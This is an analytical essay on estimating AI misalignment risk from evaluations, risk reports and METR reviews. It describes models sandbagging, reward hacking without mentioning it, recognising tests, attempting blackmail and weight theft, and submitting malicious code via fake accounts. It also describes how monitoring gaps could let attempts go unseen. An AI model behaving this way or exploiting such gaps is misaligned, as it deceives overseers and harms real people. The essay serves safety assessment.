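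Considering the possibility of a test in 96% of runs doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested. A model that raised the possibility everywhere, including with real users, would also have trouble limiting its good behaviour to tests. The important questions are how well it can tell tests from real use and whether it then acts differently. There is still a practical problem, because only 4% of runs show how the model behaves when the thought doesn't come up.

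*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure, used in Anthropic's November assessment. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

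Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. This is a good objection, because the assessor needs that estimate. Without it, the 43% would be compatible with a 0.2 or a 0.9 in the first table.

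The direction of the effect isn't obvious either, since a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capability test in which AISI asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. The most important result of the test was about the model's propensity.

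AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model's belief that a test is fake weakens an alarming result only to the extent that models without the propensity would also misbehave in a fake setting, and Mythos 5's stated belief did not reliably indicate what it would do when it thought the people were real.

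Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of the test. For a capable model, improved training corresponds to the "capability only" row of the first table, where the probability of a clean result is 0.95. Test awareness corresponds to the "capability and propensity" row, where it is 0.90. With these probabilities, even ten independent clean results would raise the odds of improved training over test awareness by a factor of only 1.7, so more tests of the same kind would do little to settle the disagreement.

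### When training changes what a clean record means

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help an assessor tell the two explanations apart. But training can make this evidence less reliable. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Google looked at how often the model reward hacked, meaning that it got a high score without doing the task as intended.

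During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

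The 11.2% and 36.4% are likelihoods an assessor needs: the probability that the model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, given that it took one. If the model never mentions a shortcut it hasn't taken, reasoning that mentions none favours "no shortcut" by a ratio of 1/0.112, or 8.9, at the start of training, but only 1/0.364, or 2.7, at the end. An assessor who still used the first ratio at the end of training would overstate the evidence by a factor of more than three.

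In this example, training pressure on the model's reasoning was enough to make mentions of shortcuts rarer, and the model need not have planned to deceive anyone. An indicator can therefore become less reliable even if the model has no strategy for passing tests, so an assessor needs to know whether training put pressure on the indicator as well as how the model scored on it. More broadly, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

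### The evidence for sandbagging

There is much less evidence that models sandbag of their own accord. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that it had no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, likewise reports that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging.

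These findings are reassuring but hard to weigh, because successful sandbagging looks the same as inability. A monitor would have to catch some other sign of sandbagging, such as a remark in the model's reasoning.

Still, the 0.6 in the second table may well be far too high for current models. If capable models with the propensity failed the test with a probability of 0.12, barely more than the 0.1 for other capable models, a failure would lower the probability of the pair from 5.0% to 1.1%. An assessor only has to show that sandbagging is rare among capable models with the propensity, though such models may be hard to find.

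### Estimating the missing likelihoods

Developers have several replies to the worry about distorted tests, and each reply is most useful as an estimate of particular numbers in the tables. In its sabotage reports on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic also argues directly that deception didn't distort the evidence.

One reply is that a new model resembles earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) notes that Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Fable 5, as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. This argument mainly supports a low prior for propensity, because a model that resembles well-behaved predecessors will probably behave well too. A developer could also use earlier models to estimate the probability of a clean result when both conditions hold, by checking how many capable models that misbehaved in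 real use had passed their propensity tests.

When developers rely on continuity, one mistaken judgement can affect a whole family of models. Mythos 5, the model in the AISI incident, is a version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards. By September Anthropic was rating alignment risk as low instead of very low, citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The model that had served as a reassuring comparison in July had become a source of doubt. Continuity is also weaker evidence after a large jump in ability, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

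To counter sandbagging, developers can train a model to show its full ability, for example by rewarding correct answers on similar tasks. This is one form of elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. Such training could reduce the probability that a model with both capability and propensity fails a capability test. If that probability fell from 0.6 to 0.3, a failed test would leave a 2.8% chance that the model has both, instead of 5.5%. If it fell to 0.1, the same as for other capable models, the chance would be about 1%.

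Elicitation through training can also give a model a skill that it didn't have, so a pass after heavy training is weaker evidence that the original model was capable. Developers can separately test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, as Anthropic did for some evaluations of Mythos 5.1. This helps to rule out refusals as the reason for a low score, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging.

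The most direct way to find out how often a test misses a bad model is to run it on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. If those models are also capable, the share that pass a propensity test estimates the 0.9 in the first table, and the share that fail a capability test estimates the 0.6 in the second. AISI used this general approach in an auditing game, announced in December 2025, that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, investigators try to work out which models have a hidden problem.

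Sample size limits how much such checks can show. Suppose researchers train 20 capable models to misbehave and the propensity test exposes every one. With 95% confidence, the true probability that such a model passes the test could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, a clean result from a new model would leave a 0.8% probability that it has both the capability and the propensity. That is far lower than 4.9%, but it assumes that the deliberately trained models resemble the ones that might go wrong by accident. The trained models may be easier to expose, for instance if researchers trained them to misbehave without also making them good at noticing tests.

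A heading in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) refers to the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models. If people who try to produce subtle misalignment find it difficult, training is less likely to produce it by accident, which lowers the prior for propensity. The difficulty doesn't show how often a test would miss a subtly misaligned model that did arise. The August *Risk Report* gives this kind of experience less weight than continuity with earlier models. It concludes from continuity that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", but from adversarially designed training only that it is "somewhat unlikely". It also relies on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

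Assessors can use interpretability to study the model under assessment itself. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in the internal activations of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then studied the effect of suppressing it. An assessor can run the same propensity test with and without the suppression. If the model behaves much worse with it, the original clean result was partly due to the model recognising the test, and the probability of a clean result with both conditions is closer to 0.9 than to 0.2. If its behaviour stays the same, that is some evidence for the lower number.

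Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may leave some of that awareness in place, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the model would act the same in real use. Suppression may also damage other abilities, and that damage alone might cause misbehaviour. Suppressing an unrelated internal signal of similar strength would be a useful control, because a change that appears in both cases is probably not due to losing awareness of the test.

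## Anthropic's sabotage reports on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

In 2025 Anthropic combined its evidence on capability, propensity and safeguards into one argument about its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", which excludes harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help. It concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they call it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had met a standard set in advance.

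*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a simpler original plan, which rested on three largely independent arguments: the model can't commit catastrophic sabotage, it doesn't intend to, and people would notice and intervene if it tried. Danger requires capability, propensity and opportunity together, so any one of these arguments would be enough if it were correct. If each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand.

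In practice, none of the three was strong enough. Current models can already carry out simple but harmful sabotage if no one monitors them. Bowman was fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out that an unusual situation might make a model depart from its normal behaviour. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to catch every serious attempt. The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe and argued against each one using a few dozen smaller claims.

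### What Anthropic claimed about Opus 4

Three general claims support most of the argument. One is that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It occasionally made mistakes in two-digit arithmetic, and it tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. This is evidence about capability (C) for any pathway that needs many correct steps in a row.

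Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks, even when testers asked it to. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task. Concealment is a capability, but this result is also evidence about opportunity (O), because even simple monitoring can stop a model that reveals what it is doing.

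The remaining claim, about propensity (P), was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. An audit with well over a dozen kinds of test found no coherent hidden goals. In extreme staged situations, though, Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail or tried to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic therefore added that clearly misaligned actions might still happen in rare, isolated contexts.

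### Nine pathways and their ratings

Each pathway ends in an event, such as a model secretly running on Anthropic's computers, that could later lead to a catastrophe. For each pathway, Anthropic rated how much each mitigating factor contributes to its confidence that the risk is low. A "strong" rating for lack of propensity therefore means that P is probably very low.

| Pathway | Bad actions needed | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other moderate or strong factors |
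|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak | Limited dependence on AI for this research |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Hidden backdoors in code | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderate on both | Strong | Moderate | None |
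| Leaking the developer's secrets | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Escaping and operating independently | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong | Limited stakes, security of the weights, capability limits |
| Running secretly inside the company | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak | Capability limits |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Limited use and access |
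| Distorting government decisions | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate | Limited use and access |

The propensity column corresponds to P and the monitoring column to the safeguards part of O. The last column mixes capability limits, which belong to C, with limited access, which belongs to O, and "limited stakes", which isn't a condition of danger because it describes how bad the outcome would be. C has no column of its own, but the column on the actions needed partly covers it, because the complexity of a pathway determines how capable a model must be. The pathway's frequency determines how persistent a propensity must be.

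### Frequent sandbagging and a single leak

Diffuse sandbagging would mean that Opus 4 regularly did safety research badly on purpose, for example by writing buggy code, reporting fake data or pursuing unpromising ideas. Each act would be easy, but to cause a catastrophe the model would have to do this very often without being noticeably worse at safety research than at other work.

Monitoring is rated weak because a model may not need to reason about sandbagging in writing when both the motive and the method are obvious, so a monitor would have nothing to detect. Anthropic also pointed out that people still took part in all the critical research, so selective sandbagging would probably at most triple the time needed for a given experiment. But most of the reassurance comes from the evidence on propensity, on the reasoning that a model with a persistent tendency to sandbag would have shown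 it somewhere.

How often a model misbehaves strongly affects whether an audit will catch it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors read 1,000 independent transcripts and recognise every bad act. The chance that the sample contains no bad act would be about 1 in 23,000 for a model that sandbags in 1% of its work, but 90% for a model that leaks secrets once in 10,000 sessions.

It is generous to assume that auditors would recognise every act of sandbagging, because it can look like ordinary incompetence. If they recognised only one case in ten, the sandbagging model's chance of escaping detection would be 37%. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes an exercise in which an automated auditor looked for ten odd behaviours that researchers had instructed a model to show. The auditor found seven, and one of the three it missed was a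 passive form of research sandbagging. The "strong" rating may therefore be too high for this pathway, even though the argument from frequency is sound.

Leaking secrets takes little skill and no persistence. Opus 4 could already read internal documents and code, and it would only have to post them on the open internet once. Anthropic counted a leak as a route to catastrophe because it assumed that its own work reduces the risk from AI, so losing its secrets to competitors would increase that risk.

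The safeguards against leaks were all weak. For example, the coding tool normally asked users to approve unfamiliar commands, but Anthropic didn't apply such precautions consistently. The case for low risk therefore depended mainly on propensity, and the evidence for that was only moderate. In simulations, Opus 4 had exposed extreme wrongdoing by its operators. But when testers gave it instructions like those in Anthropic's coding tool and let it find evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, it leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run 10 times.

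If all 110 runs were independent, the true leak rate in such situations could be as high as 2.7%, with 95% confidence. But runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike, and if each scenario counts only once, the upper limit is 24%. Anthropic acknowledged that its methods were far from ruling out rare behaviour that fits within a single transcript.

According to the report, leaks are the least well-mitigated pathway and the one most likely to lead to a significant incident, but a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways would. An assessor has to keep these judgements separate, because the probability of danger doesn't measure the size of the harm.

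### Capability limits that support the other evidence

Capability limits appear in only two rows of the table because Anthropic listed them only where they would directly stop the model. But Anthropic described them as central to many of its arguments, and they more often helped indirectly, by giving confidence that a simple monitor or alignment test would catch bad behaviour "without the model being able to undermine it".

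The evidence on P and the evidence on O therefore both depend on the model being bad at concealment. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an assessor has finished testing and is 90% sure that the model is bad at concealment. Once the assessor knows how good the model is at concealment, P and the chance that monitoring misses an attempt are independent.

| | Bad at concealment (90% likely) | Good at concealment (10% likely) | Overall |
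|---|---|---|---|
| Model has a harmful propensity | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Monitoring would miss an attempt | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Both | 0.1% | 8% | 0.89% |

Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 0.32%, just over a third of the correct 0.89%. About 90% of the joint probability comes from the unlikely case in which the model is good at concealment, because the alignment tests and the monitor then fail together. If the assessor learned that the model was good at concealment, the estimate would rise to 8%, about nine times as high, even though the model's goals and the monitor had not changed.

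Anthropic likewise warned that seriously weakening any one pillar of its argument could raise the risk substantially. The pillars are the limits on the model's capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the monitoring and security around it. Anthropic also expected that relatively near-future models might be able to subvert many of its alignment tests and safeguards. Models that could do this would weaken several parts of the argument at once.

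### Whether verbal ratings can be combined

Anthropic didn't turn the ratings into a number, saying that it didn't understand the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability. The verbal ratings don't contain enough information for readers to calculate one themselves.

Diffuse sandbagging has one strong and one weak mitigating factor, and targeted sabotage has two moderate ones. Suppose a weak factor cuts the risk to a half, a moderate one to a fifth and a strong one to a twentieth. If the factors are independent, sandbagging falls to 1/40 of its original risk and targeted sabotage to 1/25, so sandbagging is reduced more. If a weak factor instead cuts the risk to two thirds and a strong one to a tenth, sandbagging falls only to 1/15, and targeted sabotage, still at 1/25, is reduced more. Both readings of the ratings are reasonable. Comparing the remaining risks also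 requires knowing how large each was before the mitigating factors, which the ratings don't show.

Some pathways can be compared without numbers. Leaks have the same propensity rating as backdoors, a worse monitoring rating and no other moderate or strong factor, and they take less skill. As long as "moderate" means the same thing in both rows, leaks are less well protected, which is consistent with Anthropic's own view of them. But many pairs of pathways have no clear order, and Anthropic said it had no confident ranking by expected harm.

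The ratings are more useful for finding weak safeguards than for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable. Anthropic was sensible to avoid a precise figure, but a rough range would have given readers much more information than "very low". The online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" that month. The word alone didn't show whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

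### Adding up the pathways

All three conditions have to hold within a pathway, but one successful pathway is enough for serious harm. Suppose each of the nine has a probability of 0.5%, a number that Anthropic didn't give. If they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995⁹ = 0.044

or 4.4%. The total can't be more than 9 × 0.5% = 4.5%, which it reaches only if no two pathways can succeed together. If they all stand or fall together, it is just 0.5%.

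Dependence therefore has opposite effects within a pathway and across pathways. If a model is good at concealment, P and O are more likely to hold together, which raises the probability of each pathway. The pathways are also more likely to succeed together, which, for fixed individual probabilities, lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. That reduction is only partly reassuring, because the average number of successful pathways is 0.045 in every case. If the nine pathways either all succeed or all fail, the 0.5% is the probability that all nine succeed.

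Arguments about different pathways can also depend on the same evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed both of Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says the arguments on three pathways for Opus 4.6 (diffuse sandbagging, data poisoning and distorting government decisions) are weaker because they rely on the same alignment assessment, which METR didn't consider sensitive enough.

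Suppose there is a 90% chance that the assessment is sensitive. Each of these three pathways has a 0.1% probability of success if it is, and 4.1% if it isn't. The average for each pathway is again 0.5%, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1.45%, almost the same as if they were independent. But discovering that the assessment was not sensitive would raise the estimates for all three pathways at once, and the probability that at least one succeeds would rise to 11.8%.

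The total also depends on which pathways are listed. The report on Opus 4.6 has eight instead of nine, because it drops leaks. At 0.5% each, dropping one lowers the independent total from 4.4% to 3.9% without making any model safer. Anthropic argues that its pathways are representative, and that similar mitigations would also work against most routes it hasn't listed. METR accepted that low risk on all the listed pathways would indicate low risk overall. That judgement is reasonable, but it affects the total as much as any single row of the table does.

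### The Opus 4.6 report and METR's doubts

By February 2026 Anthropic could rely less on weak capabilities. It described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The propensity ratings for the eight remaining pathways did not change, but several other ratings fell. The rating for monitoring fell from strong to moderate for escape and from moderate to weak for government decisions. The rating for limited dependence on AI for safety research fell from moderate to weak.

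The argument about propensity now nearly took the form of a Bayesian calculation. Anthropic claimed that its training was relatively unlikely to produce coherent dangerous goals, which amounts to a low prior, and that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals, which is the test result. It also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, so a clean result would be improbable if the model had them. A fourth claim, that the model had limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans, supported the argument about safeguards.

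The argument depends mostly on the claim about hiding. This is because, as in the staged network test, a clean result is weak evidence against dangerous goals if a model that had them would usually get a clean result too.

METR marked itself "uncertain" about this claim. Its main worry was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios. It also listed misbehaviour that made it doubt the assessment had found everything. When METR measured how long a task the models could complete, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although METR's methods differed between the two models. After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR went from mostly agreeing with the claim about training to agreeing with it, but it was still uncertain about the claim about hiding.

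The evidence on capability had also become weaker. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. The follow-up may have corrected a misunderstanding, but may also have pressured them.

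METR had raised related doubts about Opus 4 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it only "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and dangerous goals. A model might recognise a test, or keep quiet about a bad goal, without any written reasoning. Training may have encouraged this. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, but found, after METR asked for details, that the pressure might not have been negligible.

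METR nevertheless agreed with the overall conclusion about both models. Its agreement is some evidence for that conclusion, because METR saw unpublished evidence and criticised the arguments in detail. Anthropic could veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review, which is a weakness in the arrangement, though METR reports that the only resulting change was to reword one minor issue. METR also said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

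### What weeks without an incident show

A clean record is evidence about propensity only if a harmful propensity would probably have shown itself. Let p be the prior probability of the propensity, and q the chance that it would have produced a visible incident by now. If a model without the propensity causes no incidents, then

Pr(P | no incident) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose the prior is 10%, as before, and a capable model with the propensity and a real opening would have revealed it half the time. A record without incidents then lowers P to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. If the model never had an opening, or wasn't capable of making a visible attempt, q is zero and P stays at 10%, however many weeks go by.

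Monitoring also limits q. For more than 90% of Anthropic's employees, an automated supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude's coding tool produced. For simplicity, the table assumes that a monitor checks exactly 10% of actions, chosen at random, and recognises every bad action it checks.

| Situation | Chance that the propensity would have shown (q) | P after no incident |
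|---|---|---|
| No real opening | 0% | 10% |
| One bad act, with the monitor seeing 10% of actions | 10% | 9.1% |
| A real opening that reveals the propensity half the time | 50% | 5.3% |
| Twenty separate bad acts, with the same monitor | 88% | 1.3% |

A record without incidents is therefore much better evidence against frequent sabotage than against a single leak or backdoor. METR recommended increasing the coverage from 10% to nearly 100%, which would help most with single acts. In its review of the Opus 4 report, METR had also asked Anthropic to try harder to find and document incidents, since "no concerning incidents" means little if nobody is looking. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 report that it had made only a modest effort to check how reliably people report bad behaviour. Outside the company, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on voluntary reports.

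A misaligned model would be even harder to detect if it did nothing for many months after release because it couldn't risk being caught. Anthropic accepted that a clean record wouldn't then be sufficient evidence of alignment, but thought it very unlikely that current models would adopt this strategy without earlier, clumsier models giving some warning. This is plausible while progress is gradual. But it makes the value of Opus 4.6's record as evidence depend on the records of its predecessors, and METR doubted that Opus 4.5 was similar enough to Opus 4.6 to give strong reassurance.

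A lack of public reports is better evidence for some claims about capability. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own later tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Many users would like to automate research and would have good reason to announce a success, so q should be fairly high. In contrast, a model with a harmful propensity has an incentive to hide it, and a company might have an incentive to hide an embarrassing incident.

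An assessor often doesn't know whether the model had an opportunity to cause harm. With the earlier priors of 0.5 for C, 0.1 for P and 0.4 for O, all independent, Pr(D) starts at 2%. Suppose a dangerous model would have caused a visible incident half the time, and none has occurred. Pr(D) halves to 1.0%, but P only falls from 10% to 9.1%, because most models with the propensity would have lacked the capability or the opportunity. If the company then gives the model wider access, so that O is certain, Pr(D) rises to 4.0%, which is only a fifth lower than the 5% it would have been without the clean record.

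## Anthropic's August 2026 report and its product of factors

Anthropic's earlier sabotage reports rated each pathway in words. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also assesses pathways, but it first breaks the risk from misalignment into factors that are multiplied together. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

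Anthropic wants to estimate the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations after safeguards have prevented what they can. A computation counts as misaligned if it could plausibly affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Hidden computations count too, such as scheming that never appears in the model's written reasoning.

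Anthropic argues separately that two parts of this total are low: harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, and harm outside the eight pathways it used for Opus 4.6. It divides the rest into three kinds of misalignment:

- Known misalignment is any kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a broad range of inputs, so training and testing should offer many chances to notice it.
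- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

The two unknown kinds include only severe misalignment, meaning misalignment that could contribute to one of the pathways. For each kind, the formula is

expected unmitigated harm = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

The table shows how Anthropic judged each factor.

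| Kind of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm | Low when combined with occurrence | Likely |

### How the factors differ from capability, propensity and opportunity

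The probability of occurrence is close to propensity (P), although a misaligned computation can fall well short of an attempt to do harm. The expected harm depends on what the model can do (C), what access it has (part of O), how often it acts, and how bad the results are. The unmitigated fraction covers the safeguards, which are the other part of O, but it also depends on capability, because a model that is good at evading safeguards will leave more harm unmitigated.

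Capability also affects the estimate of the first factor, because a clean test result means less if the model could have hidden its misalignment.

The formula gives an amount of harm, while Pr(D) is a probability. Suppose a known fault is certain to occur and would cause 10 units of harm, while an unknown fault has a 1% chance of occurring and would cause 1,000 units. If mitigation leaves 10% of the harm in each case, both faults contribute one unit of expected harm. Yet only the second could cause a disaster, and it probably doesn't exist.

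Working with expected harm makes the final sum easier, because expected harms can be added even if the events behind them are dependent. Calculating the chance that at least one of Opus 4's nine pathways succeeds, by contrast, requires knowing how the pathways are related.

The unmitigated fraction must be the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, not the share of incidents they miss. If nine incidents would cause 1 unit of harm each and a tenth would cause 91, safeguards that stop only the nine small ones miss 10% of the incidents but 91% of the harm. A record of how often a monitor catches bad actions therefore isn't enough to estimate the third factor.

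### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the evidence in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act.

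This claim supports most of the factors, though it isn't one of them. To argue that known misalignment is limited, Anthropic relies partly on having found no hidden misbehaviour behind the visible kind. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely partly because earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed none. Both arguments assume that Anthropic would have noticed such misbehaviour or misalignment if it existed.

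The argument about mitigation is a chain. A model that tried to cause harm would probably have to make several attempts, some of them would take place where Anthropic monitors, a monitor would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then respond. One of the main monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. If a model made 20 attempts there, and the monitor recognised every attempt it saw, the chance of missing all 20 would be

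0.75²⁰ = 0.003

But a model that knew which of its actions went unmonitored could use those actions for all 20 attempts, and this monitor would miss every one. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither named these. That doesn't establish that they were unaware of them, because a model with strong covert capabilities could have left them out deliberately.

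The first limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities did.

### Multiplying factors that share an assumption

Doubt about covert capabilities affects the factors the same way doubt about concealment did in the Opus 4 example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor is 90% sure the models lack strong covert capabilities. If the assessor is right, the probability of severe misalignment is 0.01 and the probability that mitigation fails is 0.1. If the assessor is wrong, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Within each case, misalignment and mitigation failure are independent.

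| | Claim holds (90%) | Claim fails (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misalignment occurs | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.029 |
| Mitigation fails | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.0169 |

Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 0.029 × 0.17 = 0.0049, which is about 3.4 times too low. If q is the probability that the claim holds, the size of the error is

q(1 − q) × (change in occurrence) × (change in mitigation failure) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.19 × 0.7 = 0.012

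The error disappears if the claim is certain to be true or false, or if it affects only one of the factors.

Anthropic's formula avoids the error as long as the assessor estimates mitigation for the cases where misalignment has occurred. In this example, the probability of misalignment is 0.029, of which 0.02 comes from the case where the claim fails. So if severe misalignment is present, there is a 69% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. Mitigation fails in 58% of the cases with misalignment, instead of 17%, and 0.029 × 0.58 gives the correct 0.0169.

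Anthropic's ratings seem to reflect some of this, since it calls mitigation "likely" for known misalignment but only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi thinks even "somewhat likely" is too generous, because pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about has already escaped detection. With the numbers above, mitigation works only 42% of the time, which would support this objection, but different numbers could easily support Anthropic.

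The formula has a third factor, and including it can make the error much larger. If misalignment would cause 10 units of harm when the claim holds and 50 when it fails, the correct expected harm is 0.81 units. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.07, which is too low by a factor of almost 12.

The calculation also helps decide what to improve. Halving the failure rate of mitigation when the claim holds, from 0.1 to 0.05, would reduce the joint probability by less than 3%. Evidence that halved the doubt about the claim, from 10% to 5%, would reduce the joint probability by 47%, to 0.009. Better safeguards would help much more if they also worked against a model that was trying to evade them.

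### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic presented the higher rating as a precaution, citing increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

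Raising the rating was right, and it was more than a precaution. Uncertainty about an assumption is part of the risk, so the risk rises as the uncertainty grows. In the example above, if the incidents had raised the doubt about covert capabilities from 10% to 20%, the joint probability would have risen from 0.017 to 0.033, with every other number unchanged.

Anthropic's own claims also make "very low" hard to defend as a rating of the total risk. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and as thezvi points out, the total can't be lower than one of its parts.

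### Test models on the real internet

The incidents occurred during cybersecurity evaluations that one outside company had built for Anthropic. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

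On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth, and Anthropic described all four in an alignment assessment:

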